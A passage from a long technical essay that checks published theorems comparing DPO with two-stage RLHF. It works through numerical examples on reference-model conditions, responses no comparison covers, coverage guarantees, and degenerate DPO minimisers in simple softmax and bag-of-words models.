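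### Testing the claim on two responses

Suppose the reference model gives the better response, A, a probability of 0.1 and the worse one, B, a probability of 0.9. People prefer A with probability 0.75, and β = 1. The reward gap is log 3, so the condition holds only if the reference model gives A a probability above 0.25. The condition fails because that probability is 0.1.

Two-stage RLHF multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 9 by 3. The result is 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25 for A.

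For DPO, let d = δ(π) − δ(π_ref), with A as y_w. The population loss is −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d), and its derivative is σ(d) − 0.75. The minimum is at d = log 3, which again multiplies the odds of A by 3 and gives A a probability of 0.25. The two methods therefore agree even though the condition fails. They would also agree for any other reference, because the loss depends on the reference only through d.

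Now suppose A wins every recorded comparison. DPO moves towards a probability of 1, as it does for any unanimous pair. The table shows both calculations for two other reference models.

| Reference probability of A | Condition | RLHF with the true reward | DPO, A wins 75% | DPO, A always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | fails | 0.25 | 0.25 | tends to 1 |
| 0.3 | holds | 0.56 | 0.56 | tends to 1 |
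| 0.5 | holds | 0.75 | 0.75 | tends to 1 |

Whether the methods agree depends on the labels, and the condition makes no difference in either column. The methods disagree in the last column because it compares DPO on unanimous labels with RLHF on the true reward. If two-stage RLHF were fitted to the same unanimous labels, it would also tend to 1.

### Where the proof goes wrong

To show that the methods diverge when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF-optimal policy and tilt it slightly towards y_w, so that δ(π) rises by some amount h. They then calculate the change in the DPO loss as the pair's share of the data times

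log[ σ(Δ) / σ(Δ + βh) ].

This is negative, so the tilted policy has a lower loss and the RLHF-optimal policy can't be DPO's optimum.

The calculation counts only the comparisons that y_w wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a finite Δ, y_l wins some of them, and the tilt raises the loss on those. With p = σ(Δ) and q = σ(Δ + βh), the full change per comparison is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

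This is the KL divergence between two biased coins, which is never negative. In the example, adjusting the policy to make A and B equally likely raises q from 0.75 to 0.9. The loss then falls by 0.18 if we count only A's wins, but rises by 0.09 if we count all the comparisons. So the claimed divergence does come from treating each recorded winner as certain to win.

The calculation also doesn't use the violated condition. It uses only one fact about the reference, that δ(π_r) − δ(π_ref) equals Δ/β, which is true of every reference. If the step were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF disagree even when the condition holds, contradicting the other half of the same theorem. According to that half, the RLHF-optimal policy is a stationary point of the DPO loss, which is correct only if both responses win some of the time. The two halves make different assumptions about the labels.

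In the main text, Yang and colleagues call the assumption essential to the substitution behind DPO, but at the start of the appendix of proofs they concede that the substitution holds whatever the sign of δ(π_r). They argue there that the equivalence of the objectives depends on the assumption instead, because the DPO loss always pushes δ(π) upwards and so has its optimum at infinity. This is again the case of a response that never loses. Later, when proving a guarantee for their own method, they give the DPO optimum as δ(π_ref) + Δ/β, which is exactly the RLHF optimum.

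Most datasets record only one verdict per pair, so the loss developers minimise in practice treats the recorded winner as certain. But this makes the problem one of sampling, and it affects good reference models as much as bad ones.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) doesn't need this condition on how the reference ranks the responses. It proves that the DPO and RLHF policies coincide when their penalty weights match, even if the raters have different tastes. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reaches the same result for two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model. That case is less informative here because such a reference always satisfies the condition.

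No published rebuttal seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest to one is the *Conditional DPO / RLHF Reproduction Poster*, an audit of the paper's mathematics for finite sets of responses. It is part of an effort, described in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, to have coding agents reproduce the main claims of every paper at the conference. The audit involved no language-model training and did not reproduce the benchmark results. According to the poster, official verdicts come from the organisers' software.

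### Does the gradient vanish?

Yang and colleagues separately argue that training can trap the policy in the undesirable space because of how the DPO gradient weights each pair. The weight is σ(−β(δ(π) − δ(π_ref))), which they say is small when δ(π_ref) is very negative and shrinks further as the policy improves.

The first part is wrong at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5 however badly the reference model ranks it. The weight does shrink later, and in the example it is 0.1 when A and B become equally likely. If A wins every comparison, the update at that point has a fifth of its original weight but is still in the right direction, and the policy goes on to favour A.

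If A wins three-quarters of the comparisons, the labels favoring A push its probability up and those favoring B push it down, for a net push of 0.75 − σ(d). This starts at 0.25, reaches zero when A has a probability of 0.25, and would be −0.15 if A and B were equally likely. A's probability stops below one half because the optimum is 0.25, so a stronger gradient would get it there sooner but would not raise it further.

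The argument has more force for the language model that Yang and colleagues measured. For a pair with δ(π_ref) one standard deviation below zero, at −46.69, and β = 0.1, the weight falls below 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally likely, so training could easily end before the policy gets that far. RLHF would also leave this pair ranked the wrong way. With Δ/β around 0.20, its optimum is barely above the reference, and a DPO policy that reached even odds would far overshoot it.

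A similar answer applies to Yang and colleagues' comparison of DPO with margin ranking, which trains a model to score one item above another by a set amount. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, δ(π_ref) − δ(π)), which is zero once the policy is no worse than the reference on that pair. They interpret δ(π_ref) as DPO's target margin, which is negative if the reference ranks the pair the wrong way. But in the same limit, the KL penalty overwhelms the reward, so the RLHF-optimal policy is the reference itself.

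### What survives

Both RLHF and DPO can leave the worse response more likely, which is a limitation of KL-penalised training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this for RLHF in another appendix, where they call the result the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. Whenever δ(π_ref) is strictly below −Δ/β, the RLHF-optimal policy is in their undesirable space. They suggest adjusting β to fix this for RLHF, and that works equally well for DPO. In the example, β = 0.5 makes A and B equally likely under either method, and β = 0.25 gives A a probability of 0.9.

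They are also right that a policy can raise a response's probability relative to the reference without preferring that response, and that the loss curve can hide this. As the policy's probability of A in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the population loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56 and A's implicit reward rises above B's. Any accuracy score based on implicit rewards would count the pair as correct, even though the policy still chooses B three times in four. An explicit reward model with perfect accuracy would be no more informative about the final policy. Developers can detect the problem by comparing π(y_w|x) with π(y_l|x), both of which DPO training already computes.

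The earlier paper *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that both reference models and models trained with DPO or RLHF ranked pairs poorly on most preference datasets. It also calculated how accurately an ideally trained model could rank the pairs, given its reference. That accuracy was below 100%, but actual models fell far short of it, so the reference explains only part of the failure.

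A good policy may not need to rank every pair correctly by probability. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long responses tend to have tiny probabilities. A model might explain a proof correctly almost every time and still give any particular wording of the explanation a lower probability than "I don't know". Making the dataset's exact wording more probable than the refusal wouldn't necessarily improve what the model writes.

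### Constrained preference optimization

Yang and colleagues propose to enforce the ranking with constrained preference optimization (CPO). They add γ times the average of δ(π) to the RLHF objective, where γ sets the strength of the bonus, and derive a DPO-style loss from the conditions for an optimum:

L_CPO(π) = − average of log σ( β(δ(π) − δ(π_ref)) − m ), with m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

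The margin m raises the target for each pair, and raises it most when the reference gives either response a low probability. With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary DPO. In the example, m is about 11.1γ, so any γ above 0.099 makes the optimal policy favour A. Yang and colleagues use γ = 0.25 in their main experiments. That value would give A a probability of 0.84 here, compared with 0.25 under RLHF. CPO therefore changes the objective rather than restoring an equivalence that DPO had lost.

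The derivation also has a problem, because the modified RLHF objective has no maximum for any positive γ. As the probability of y_l goes to zero, the KL divergence stays finite but the bonus, which contains −γ log π(y_l|x), grows without limit, so the conditions used to derive CPO can describe at most a local maximum. For a single pair, the CPO loss has a finite minimum when both responses sometimes win, but with unanimous labels it keeps falling without reaching a minimum, as DPO's does.

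The printed margin is also hard to reconcile with the experiments. A response of 300 tokens, each with a typical probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 10^(−29). With γ = 0.25, m would exceed 10^28 and the gradient weight would be 1 on every pair throughout training. Changing γ from 0.1 to 0.4 would then have no effect, but the reported win rates vary between 20 and 28 per cent over that range. Presumably the code rescales the probabilities or uses the constant margin described in the paper as a simpler option.

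Whatever the exact implementation, CPO did better than DPO in the reported results. On ArenaHard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.6 after CPO and 28.9 after DPO, and the 90 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap. The gain was smaller on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, with length-adjusted scores of 26.6 for CPO and 25.1 for DPO. Yang and colleagues also proposed a version with a hard constraint, but they haven't tested it in training.

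In a more direct test, they damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. The condition failed for 53, 57 and 60 per cent of pairs, respectively. DPO's length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0, and CPO's were 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3. CPO clearly works better than DPO with a bad reference, but it still scored below the 34.0 it reached with the undamaged reference and the same judge.

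This doesn't establish that correcting the ranking causes the improvement. Yang and colleagues also tried DPO with every negative δ(π_ref) replaced by zero, which makes the target policy favour y_w on every pair. It scored 23.9, about ten points below CPO with the same undamaged reference. They conclude that CPO's margin does more than prevent negative targets. The margin may help simply by strengthening the training signal, because a positive margin raises the initial gradient weight above 0.5 on every pair, including pairs that the reference already ranks correctly.

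## Responses that no comparison mentions

A language model can write far more responses to a prompt than any dataset compares, and the DPO loss has no term for the responses left out. Examples with only two possible responses hide this weakness, because the two probabilities sum to one and their ratio therefore determines the whole policy.

### Different policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset compares only A and B, people prefer A with probability 0.75, and β = 1. The reference probabilities of A and B cancel, so the population loss is

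−0.75 log σ(u) − 0.25 log σ(−u), where u = log(π(A)/π(B)).

The loss is lowest when π(A) is three times π(B). The probability of C doesn't appear in it, so every policy of the form (0.75(1 − c), 0.25(1 − c), c) minimises the loss, for any c below 1. The table shows two of these policies.

| | A | B | C | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cautious policy | 0.711 | 0.237 | 0.053 | 0.14 |
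| Its implicit rewards | 0.46 | −0.64 | −0.64 | |
| Runaway policy | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.90 | 1.77 |
| Its implicit rewards | −1.8 | −2.9 | 2.2 | |

Both policies have a loss of 0.562. The runaway policy chooses C nine times in ten, although nobody has judged C, and gives it an implicit reward far above those of A and B. That reward is not evidence that C is good, because probabilities sum to 1 and C has to gain the 0.80 probability that A and B together lose. If there were many unseen responses, the loss wouldn't determine how the gain was divided among them either.

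If C is really no better than B, the cautious policy maximises the KL-penalised RLHF objective, which DPO is meant to optimise, under the true reward. With B's reward set to zero, it scores 0.64 on this objective, compared with 0.49 for the untrained reference and −1.69 for the runaway policy. Among all the policies with the lowest DPO loss, the closest to the reference gives C a probability of 0.112, but minimising the loss does not select that policy over the others.

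Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, note that multiplying π(y_w) and π(y_l) by a common factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine how much probability is left for other responses. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with infinitely many comparisons of responses drawn from a fixed distribution, minimising the loss gives the right ratios among the responses this distribution can produce but leaves the probabilities of all others arbitrary. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* points out that with finite data, the minimisers can include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses that never appear in the dataset.

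IPO also leaves the probability of an uncompared response undetermined. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues take a uniform reference over three responses and a dataset that includes only two of them, and find that the IPO loss has infinitely many minimisers. In the example above, IPO would set the ratio of A to B at e^0.25, about 1.28, instead of 3, but c would still be free. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data distribution can produce exactly the same responses as the reference. IPO's finite target therefore limits how far apart the probabilities of two compared responses can move, but it doesn't stop both from losing probability to a third response.

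Two-stage RLHF lacks the same information. The reward loss fixes r(A) − r(B) at log 3 but does not constrain r(C). If the reward model scores C the same as B, the second stage produces the cautious policy. If it scores C higher than B by log 162, about 5.1, the second stage produces the runaway policy. So the two methods still have the same set of solutions here, though they may pick different ones.

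### Are PPO's solutions a subset of DPO's?

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem that the policies obtainable by fitting a reward model and then running PPO are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. "PPO" here means an exact solution of the second stage, not an actual training run.

Half of the theorem, that every PPO solution minimises the DPO loss, follows from the argument for claim (b) in the opening section. For the other half, Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses and one comparison, in which y1 beats y2.

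| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the only comparison prefers y1 to y2, and the reference model gives y1 and y2 equal probability and y3 zero probability. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(y2)/π(y1))^β), which is zero whenever y2 has probability zero and y1 does not. DPO can therefore put probability 0.9 on y3. PPO can't, because its reinforcement learning stage multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), which leaves y3 at zero for any finite reward.

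The example is special in having a noiseless label and a reference that gives y3 a probability of exactly zero. The noiseless label is why y2 vanishes from both solutions, but the theorem also holds with noisy labels. If y1 won only 75 per cent of the time, DPO could still move any amount of probability to y3, while PPO could move none.

The subset is proper, however, only because of the zero. If the labels are noisy and the reference gives every response nonzero probability, then any DPO solution that also does so is a PPO solution. Its implicit reward, used as the reward model, has the lowest possible loss, and the second stage then returns the original DPO policy.

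Language models never assign a response a probability of exactly zero, because the softmax function exponentiates the model's raw scores (its logits) and divides each result by their total. The theorem isn't a good approximation for very small probabilities, because with a typical β, PPO can reach an improbable response without an extreme reward. Suppose the reference gives y3 a probability of 10^(−30). For PPO to end with 0.9 on y3 and 0.1 on y1, the reward model has to score y3 higher than y1 by about 71β. When β = 1, that gap is 71, which a reward model is unlikely to produce by accident. When β = 0.1, it is only 7.1, the gap at which a reward model predicts that y3 will win 99.9 per cent of comparisons with y1. A reward model trained on nothing like y3 could easily make an error that large.

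### Coverage as a number

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give the most developed argument that DPO needs better coverage than RLHF. They object that earlier counterexamples, including one by Xu and colleagues, assume deterministic preferences, which would require infinite true rewards. They instead assume that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward r* lies between −R and R, and the dataset's responses come from π_ref.

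They define two coverage conditions:

- *Global coverage*: the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most some constant C_glo for every response and every policy π.
- *Local coverage*: the ratio is at most a constant C_ε for every response and every policy whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most ε.

Both constants measure how much more often a policy might give a response than it appears in the data. The local condition covers fewer policies, so C_ε is never larger than C_glo.

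Song and colleagues' negative result for DPO is Proposition 4.1. It assumes that the trained policy's implicit reward is close to the true reward, with an average squared error of at most ε_dpo over responses drawn from π_ref. This assumption favours DPO, because it requires the level of the reward to be right as well as the differences, and the level can't be learned from comparisons. Even so, they prove that if global coverage fails, some policy that meets the assumption scores minus infinity on the KL-penalised objective.

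The proof again uses three responses, of which π_ref produces only y1 and y2. It starts from the optimal policy, which gives y3 no probability, and lowers the implicit rewards of y1 and y2 by the same small amount, √ε_dpo. This multiplies their probabilities by exp(−√ε_dpo/β), and the remaining probability goes to y3. If β = 1 and √ε_dpo = 0.01, y3 receives about 1 per cent. Because π_ref gives y3 zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

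That result is extreme only because π_ref(y3) is exactly zero. If π_ref(y3) were 10^(−30), the same 1 per cent would add only about 0.64 to the KL divergence. Unlike the runaway policy, this policy stays close to the optimum on the responses that people have compared.

Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO. The reference gives y1 and y2 a probability of one half each, and even a policy with the lowest possible population loss can put some of its probability on y3. (They give the optimal log-ratio of y1 to y2 as p/β, where p is the probability that y1 wins. The correct value is the gap given earlier, (2p − 1)/(2β). The conclusion is unaffected, since any fixed ratio leaves the probability of y3 free.)

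### The two guarantees

The positive results bound how far each method can fall short of the best policy, π*. Both rely on one inequality. Let r̂ be the learned reward, explicit or implicit, let π̂ be its optimal policy and let J be the KL-penalised objective under the true reward. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (average of r* − r̂ under π*) − (average of r* − r̂ under π̂).

The policy π̂ is already the best one for r̂, so π* can beat it only to the extent that r̂ is wrong. The bound is large if r̂ underrates the responses π* would give or overrates those π̂ gives.

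Training controls the error only on responses like those in the data. If neither policy gives any response more than C times as often as π_ref does, a squared error averaged over pairs of responses can grow by at most C² in moving from π_ref to the two policies, and the error itself by at most C. For DPO, this gives

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo √ε_dpo),

where the O hides a fixed numerical factor. Global coverage is therefore enough for DPO, provided that the implicit reward is accurate on the data. That proviso matters, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) disputes that global coverage is sufficient, because a limited policy class may be unable to express an accurate reward.

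For RLHF, Song and colleagues add the assumption that the explicit reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy then can't go too far from the reference:

KL(π_RLHF, π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

Substituting the formula for the optimal policy into the definition of the KL divergence gives the average of r̂/β under π_RLHF, minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the average of r̂/β under π_ref. The KL divergence is therefore at most the first average minus the second, and both averages lie between −R′/β and R′/β.

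With the policy confined to this region, the local constant can replace the global one:

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ O(C_ε √ε_reward), with ε = 2R′/β,

where ε_reward is the reward model's average squared error over responses from π_ref. Song and colleagues conclude that RLHF can succeed with partial coverage while DPO needs global coverage, and suggest that this helps explain why online reinforcement learning often does better in practice.

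### Does the separation hold up?

The guarantee for RLHF assumes a bounded reward model, whereas the guarantee for DPO lets the implicit reward take any value. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without the bound on the reward model, their counterexample would also apply to RLHF, because if the learned reward of y3 went to infinity, the policy would always choose y3. They consider an infinite reward unrealistic, since a neural network doesn't output infinite values and developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. They argue that no natural policy class puts a similar limit on DPO's implicit reward.

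This is a fair description of common practice, but the difference between the methods' guarantees then comes from the bound, which developers can add to DPO too. Song and colleagues prove that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if it considered only policies with a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β. Their hybrid method, HyPO, builds on this idea. As with deterministic labels, RLHF's protection comes from how developers treat the reward model.

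Bounding the reward doesn't prevent serious damage either. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the reward model's scores must lie between −2 and 2. It could score A at −0.9, B at −2 and C at 2, which fits the comparisons of A and B perfectly. The second stage would then give C a probability of 0.75. This is a large error under the RLHF theorem, which averages the error over responses from π_ref, and a tenth of those are C. But a small dataset can miss C. Ten comparisons contain twenty sampled responses, and the chance that none of them is C is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent.

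When a response is rare enough, even a large error in its reward barely changes the average error over π_ref. Another construction by Song and colleagues shows this without any zero probabilities. They use it to show that DPO can have a very large KL divergence in the reverse order, KL(π_ref, π), but it applies equally to an explicit reward model. Suppose the true reward is zero for every response, β = 1, and the learned reward is exactly right except for one response, which it overrates by 10, a score a network can easily output. If π_ref gives that response a probability of 1 in 10,000, the average squared error is only 0.01. The optimal policy for the learned reward still gives the response a probability of 0.69, because exp(10) is about 22,000.

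Every softmax model gives every response some probability, so if responses have a maximum length, both constants are finite and neither coverage condition strictly fails. But the constants are enormous. Suppose the least likely response has a reference probability of e^(−1000), which is quite possible for a response of a few hundred tokens. A policy that always gave this response would have a probability ratio to the reference model of e^1000, so C_glo is at least that large.

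The local constant, C_ε, is hardly smaller. With R′ = 5 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 100. A policy that gives the improbable response 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise follows the reference, has a KL divergence of 99.7, which is within the limit, so C_ε is at least a tenth of e^1000. Song and colleagues note that a bounded KL divergence can still allow exponentially large ratios, so they assume that C_ε is reasonably small. But if the policy class is unrestricted, C_ε can be small only if C_glo is fairly small too.

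The formula for the optimal policy gives a stronger version of the RLHF result. When the reward r̂ lies between −R′ and R′, exp(r̂/β) is at most exp(R′/β) and Z is at least exp(−R′/β), so no response can become more than exp(2R′/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. This limit holds however poor the coverage is, and DPO has no equivalent. The limit gives real protection when R′ = 1 and β = 1, where it is a factor of 7.4, but very little when R′ = 5 and β = 0.1, where it is e^100, or about 10^43.

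Others attribute similar weaknesses to both methods. Xiong and colleagues say that explicit reward models also tend to perform poorly on responses unlike their training data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, argue that both DPO and RLHF lack pessimism, meaning that neither lowers a reward estimate for being uncertain. If response a1 has a slightly higher estimated reward than a2 but a much more uncertain one, a pessimistic method would choose a2, whereas DPO and RLHF both favour a1. Barla and colleagues say that methods without pessimism can do badly when the data cover the best policy well but not the whole policy class. Song and colleagues likewise conjecture that covering only the best policy isn't enough for RLHF, because a KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism. They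 also leave open whether RLHF needs local coverage at all.

### Which solution does training find?

All the negative results so far show that a bad policy can have a low loss, but not that gradient descent starting from the reference would reach such a policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that they consider only the statistical side of each algorithm.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves the probability of an uncovered response unchanged, which would rule out the runaway policy. This can't be true in general. In the three-response example, C has whatever probability A and B leave over, so it stays at 0.10 only if their total stays at 0.90. If each response has its own logit, the step leaves C's logit unchanged, but C's probability can still change because the softmax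 divides by a sum that includes the other responses.

Gradient descent raises the logit of A and lowers that of B by equal amounts until they differ by log 3. This multiplies the weight of A by √3 and divides that of B by √3, so the weights of A, B and C go from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to 0.779, 0.260 and 0.10. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the policy (0.684, 0.228, 0.088), which makes C slightly less likely than before. Infinitely many other policies, including the runaway policy, also minimize the loss, but training never comes near the runaway policy.

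Two-stage RLHF reaches the same policy. If the reward model has a separate number for each response and starts at zero, training moves r(A) to 0.55 and r(B) to −0.55 and leaves r(C) at zero. The second stage then multiplies the reference probabilities by the same factors as DPO. So the two methods can still produce the same policy when some responses appear in no comparison, as long as neither method directly adjusts those responses.

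An unseen response can also gain probability, and here the reference's ranking of the pair does matter. If the reference is changed to (0.05, 0.85, 0.10), it strongly favours B, the worse response. B then loses much more weight than A gains, and C rises from 0.10 to 0.15. If A won every comparison, C would peak at about 0.20, when A and B were equally likely, and would then fall as A's probability kept rising. Pan and colleagues are right that the loss gives no signal to promote a good response that is missing from the data, but such a response may still gain or lose probability as a side effect.

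If the reference is uniform and each response has its own logit, plain gradient descent can never raise the probability of an unseen response above its starting value. Each comparison raises one seen logit and lowers another by the same amount, so the sum of the seen logits never changes. These logits start out equal, and for a fixed sum, the total of their exponentials is smallest when they are equal. That total therefore can't fall below its starting value, while the unseen logits don't change.

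One experiment by Song and colleagues gave a puzzling result. They created 500 responses with true rewards drawn at random between −10 and 10, sampled 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 250, and trained with DPO for 5,000 steps, treating each response as independent. They report that the average probability of the 250 unseen responses rose, but with softmax logits and a uniform start, it should have fallen. A possible explanation is that the paper's printed formula for its policies divides each response's score by the sum of the scores without exponentiating them. Under that formula, a losing response loses more weight than a winning one gains, so unseen responses become more likely. If this explains the rise, the result doesn't show what DPO does to a softmax model.

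Xu and colleagues tested a small neural network on eight made-up prompts and eight responses, with a different response correct for each prompt. Their randomly generated preference dataset covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of several unseen responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model similarly gave some unseen responses high scores, but the policy trained with PPO gave them low probabilities and learned the correct answers.

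A probability of 0.11 is close to what a uniform reference would give each of eight responses. With independent logits, an unseen response could have gained little probability, so the rise to 0.23 probably came from parameters the network shares between prompts. For example, a response that often wins for other prompts could become more likely for this one too.

Xu and colleagues credit PPO's success to its explicit KL penalty, which applies to the responses that the policy generates, but the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A KL penalty pulls a probability back towards its reference value, not below it. In the exact solution, an unseen response falls below its reference probability only if its exp(r/β) is below the average under the reference. PPO may therefore have succeeded because the reward model scored the correct responses higher. The test shows that DPO training can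 favour unseen responses, but it is a single toy problem and doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reward model. Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on full language models.

### When shared features fill the gap

In a real network, learning about one response changes the scores of others. This can do harm, as it probably did in the eight-prompt test, but it is also the only way for either method to learn anything about responses it hasn't seen. Song and colleagues illustrate the benefit in their Example 6.1, where each of three responses has two numerical features:

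φ(y1) = (1, 0), φ(y2) = (1/2, 1/2), φ(y3) = (0, 1).

The logit and the reward of each response are both weighted sums of its features. The reference uses equal weights, so it gives each response a probability of one third. The data compare only y1 and y2.

Because φ(y3) equals 2φ(y2) − φ(y1), the reward of y3 must be 2r(y2) − r(y1), so y3 is better than y2 by the same amount that y2 is better than y1. The comparisons don't include y3, but they cover the features, so comparisons of y1 and y2 determine the whole policy and c is no longer free.

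Song and colleagues give the true reward weights as (10, 1) and say that training will raise the probability of y3 and lower those of y1 and y2. These weights must be reversed, since they give y1 the highest reward, 10, and y3 the lowest, 1. With weights of (1, 10), the rewards of y1, y2 and y3 are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the probabilities change as described. For β = 1, the optimal policy gives y3 a probability of 0.989, y2 0.011 and y1 0.0001.

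DPO thus lowers the probability of both responses in the data, including the preferred one. In this example, y2 ends up below one third at any value of β. This is correct here because the probability moves to a response that is better than either, although researchers have often seen DPO lower both probabilities and treated it as a warning sign. An explicit reward model with the same features would extrapolate in the same way and lead to the same policy.

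A larger simulation gave a similar result. Song and colleagues created 100 responses with 16 features each and sampled 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 50. Those 50 did not include the best response, but their features varied enough to determine all 16 reward weights. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell, while that of the best response rose.

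One-sided labels are still a problem when responses share features. In Example 6.1, y2 beats y1 with probability 0.989, so ten labels would all favour y2 about 90 per cent of the time. If they did, the gap between y2 and y1 would grow without limit during training, and y3 would move ahead of y2 by the same growing amount. The policy would tend towards always choosing y3, which no rater had seen.

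The accuracy of the extrapolation also depends on how well the features capture answer quality. If y3 were a terrible answer with features (0, 1), the comparisons of y1 and y2 would be the same, and both methods would still give y3 a probability of 0.989.

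## One comparison for each prompt

Most preference datasets have many prompts and one labelled pair for each. The observed preference in each pair is therefore unanimous, and the data include none of the other responses the model could give to that prompt. The model also has far more parameters than there are pairs, so it can usually fit every label. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues show that a policy can then minimise the DPO loss while almost never giving the preferred responses.

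### Minimisers that abandon the preferred responses

The formal result leaves out prompts. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response (Assumption 1). If every combination of prompt and response has its own parameter, the same reasoning applies to each prompt.

Under this assumption the pairs don't constrain one another, so each behaves like the single unanimous pair discussed earlier. Proposition 1 states that at any global minimiser, for any positive β and every pair,

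π(y_w) π_ref(y_l) / (π(y_l) π_ref(y_w)) → ∞.

If the reference policy gives each response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the policies that minimise the DPO loss are those that give every dispreferred response zero probability and every preferred response a positive probability (Corollary 1).

A policy still qualifies if it gives each preferred response a probability of only one in a million and nearly everything else to responses nobody has judged. A softmax model can't reach a probability of exactly zero, but it can come close. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the loss is about 0.000001 for a pair whose preferred response has a probability of 10^(−6) and whose rejected response has a probability of 10^(−12).

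Fisch and colleagues expect this degeneration in typical preference datasets unless developers add more regularisation. The corollary doesn't establish that, since it describes where the loss is lowest and not where training goes. Under Assumption 1, training actually goes somewhere else. For a prompt with one pair, plain gradient descent raises the logit of y_w by some amount s, lowers that of y_l by the same amount and leaves the other logits alone, so

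1/π(y_w) = 1 + (π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)) e^(−2s) + (π_ref(others)/π_ref(y_w)) e^(−s).

Both exponential terms shrink as s grows, so the preferred response's probability rises at every step, whatever the reference, and tends towards 1. This is still overfitting to a single label. The preferred response's probability can fall towards 0 only if responses share parameters, as they do in every language model.

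### A model with three tokens

The simplest case with shared parameters is a bag-of-words model, which draws each token of a response independently and ignores order. Take three tokens, a, b and c, and responses of two tokens each. People prefer "a b" to "b c", and the reference is uniform. The preferred response has one more a and one fewer c, and the b's cancel, so each step of gradient descent raises the logit of a and lowers that of c by equal amounts. After some training the logits are (t, 0, −t), and

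π("a b") = e^t / (e^t + 1 + e^(−t))².

| t | "a b" (preferred) | "b c" (dispreferred) | "a a" (never compared) | Loss, β = 1 | Loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.31 |

The loss falls steadily, and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly from the first step. The probability of "a b" peaks at about 0.165 when t is 0.83, drops below its starting value when t passes 1.87, and then tends to zero. The model has learned to favor a and avoid c, and the response that best fits this pattern is "a a".

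In this example, every update points in the same direction, (1, 0, −1), and β affects only its size. Training therefore passes through the same series of policies for every β, but at a different speed, as it does with a single pair.

Fisch and colleagues describe this model in two propositions. The early rise of "a b" is consistent with the first, Proposition 2, because it concerns an upper bound on the probability of the preferred response, not the probability itself. In the example the bound is e^(−t). It starts at 1, well above the true probability of 0.11, so it can fall to 0.37 while the true probability rises to 0.16. By t = 5 the two are nearly equal.

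The bound falls strictly only if the preferred response contains a token whose advantage in count is below the largest, as b's is in "a b". The proposition's condition, that the two responses differ in their counts of more than one token, is too weak. If "a a" beats "c c", the counts of two tokens differ, but the bound stays at 1 and the probability of "a a" rises towards 1.

According to Proposition 3, the response that repeats the token with the largest advantage gains probability. The proposition can't be correct as printed, because it sets a difference between two probabilities equal to a quantity that can grow without limit. The proof uses log-probabilities instead, which gives log π("a b") − log π("a a") = −t in this example, matching the table.

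The overlap between the two responses makes a large difference. If "a b" had beaten "c c" instead of "b c", the logits would be (t, t, −2t), and the probability of "a b" would rise from 0.11 towards 0.25. When training has made the log-probability of the preferred response 6 higher than that of the dispreferred one, "a b" has a probability of 0.24 if it was preferred to "c c" and 0.045 if it was preferred to "b c".

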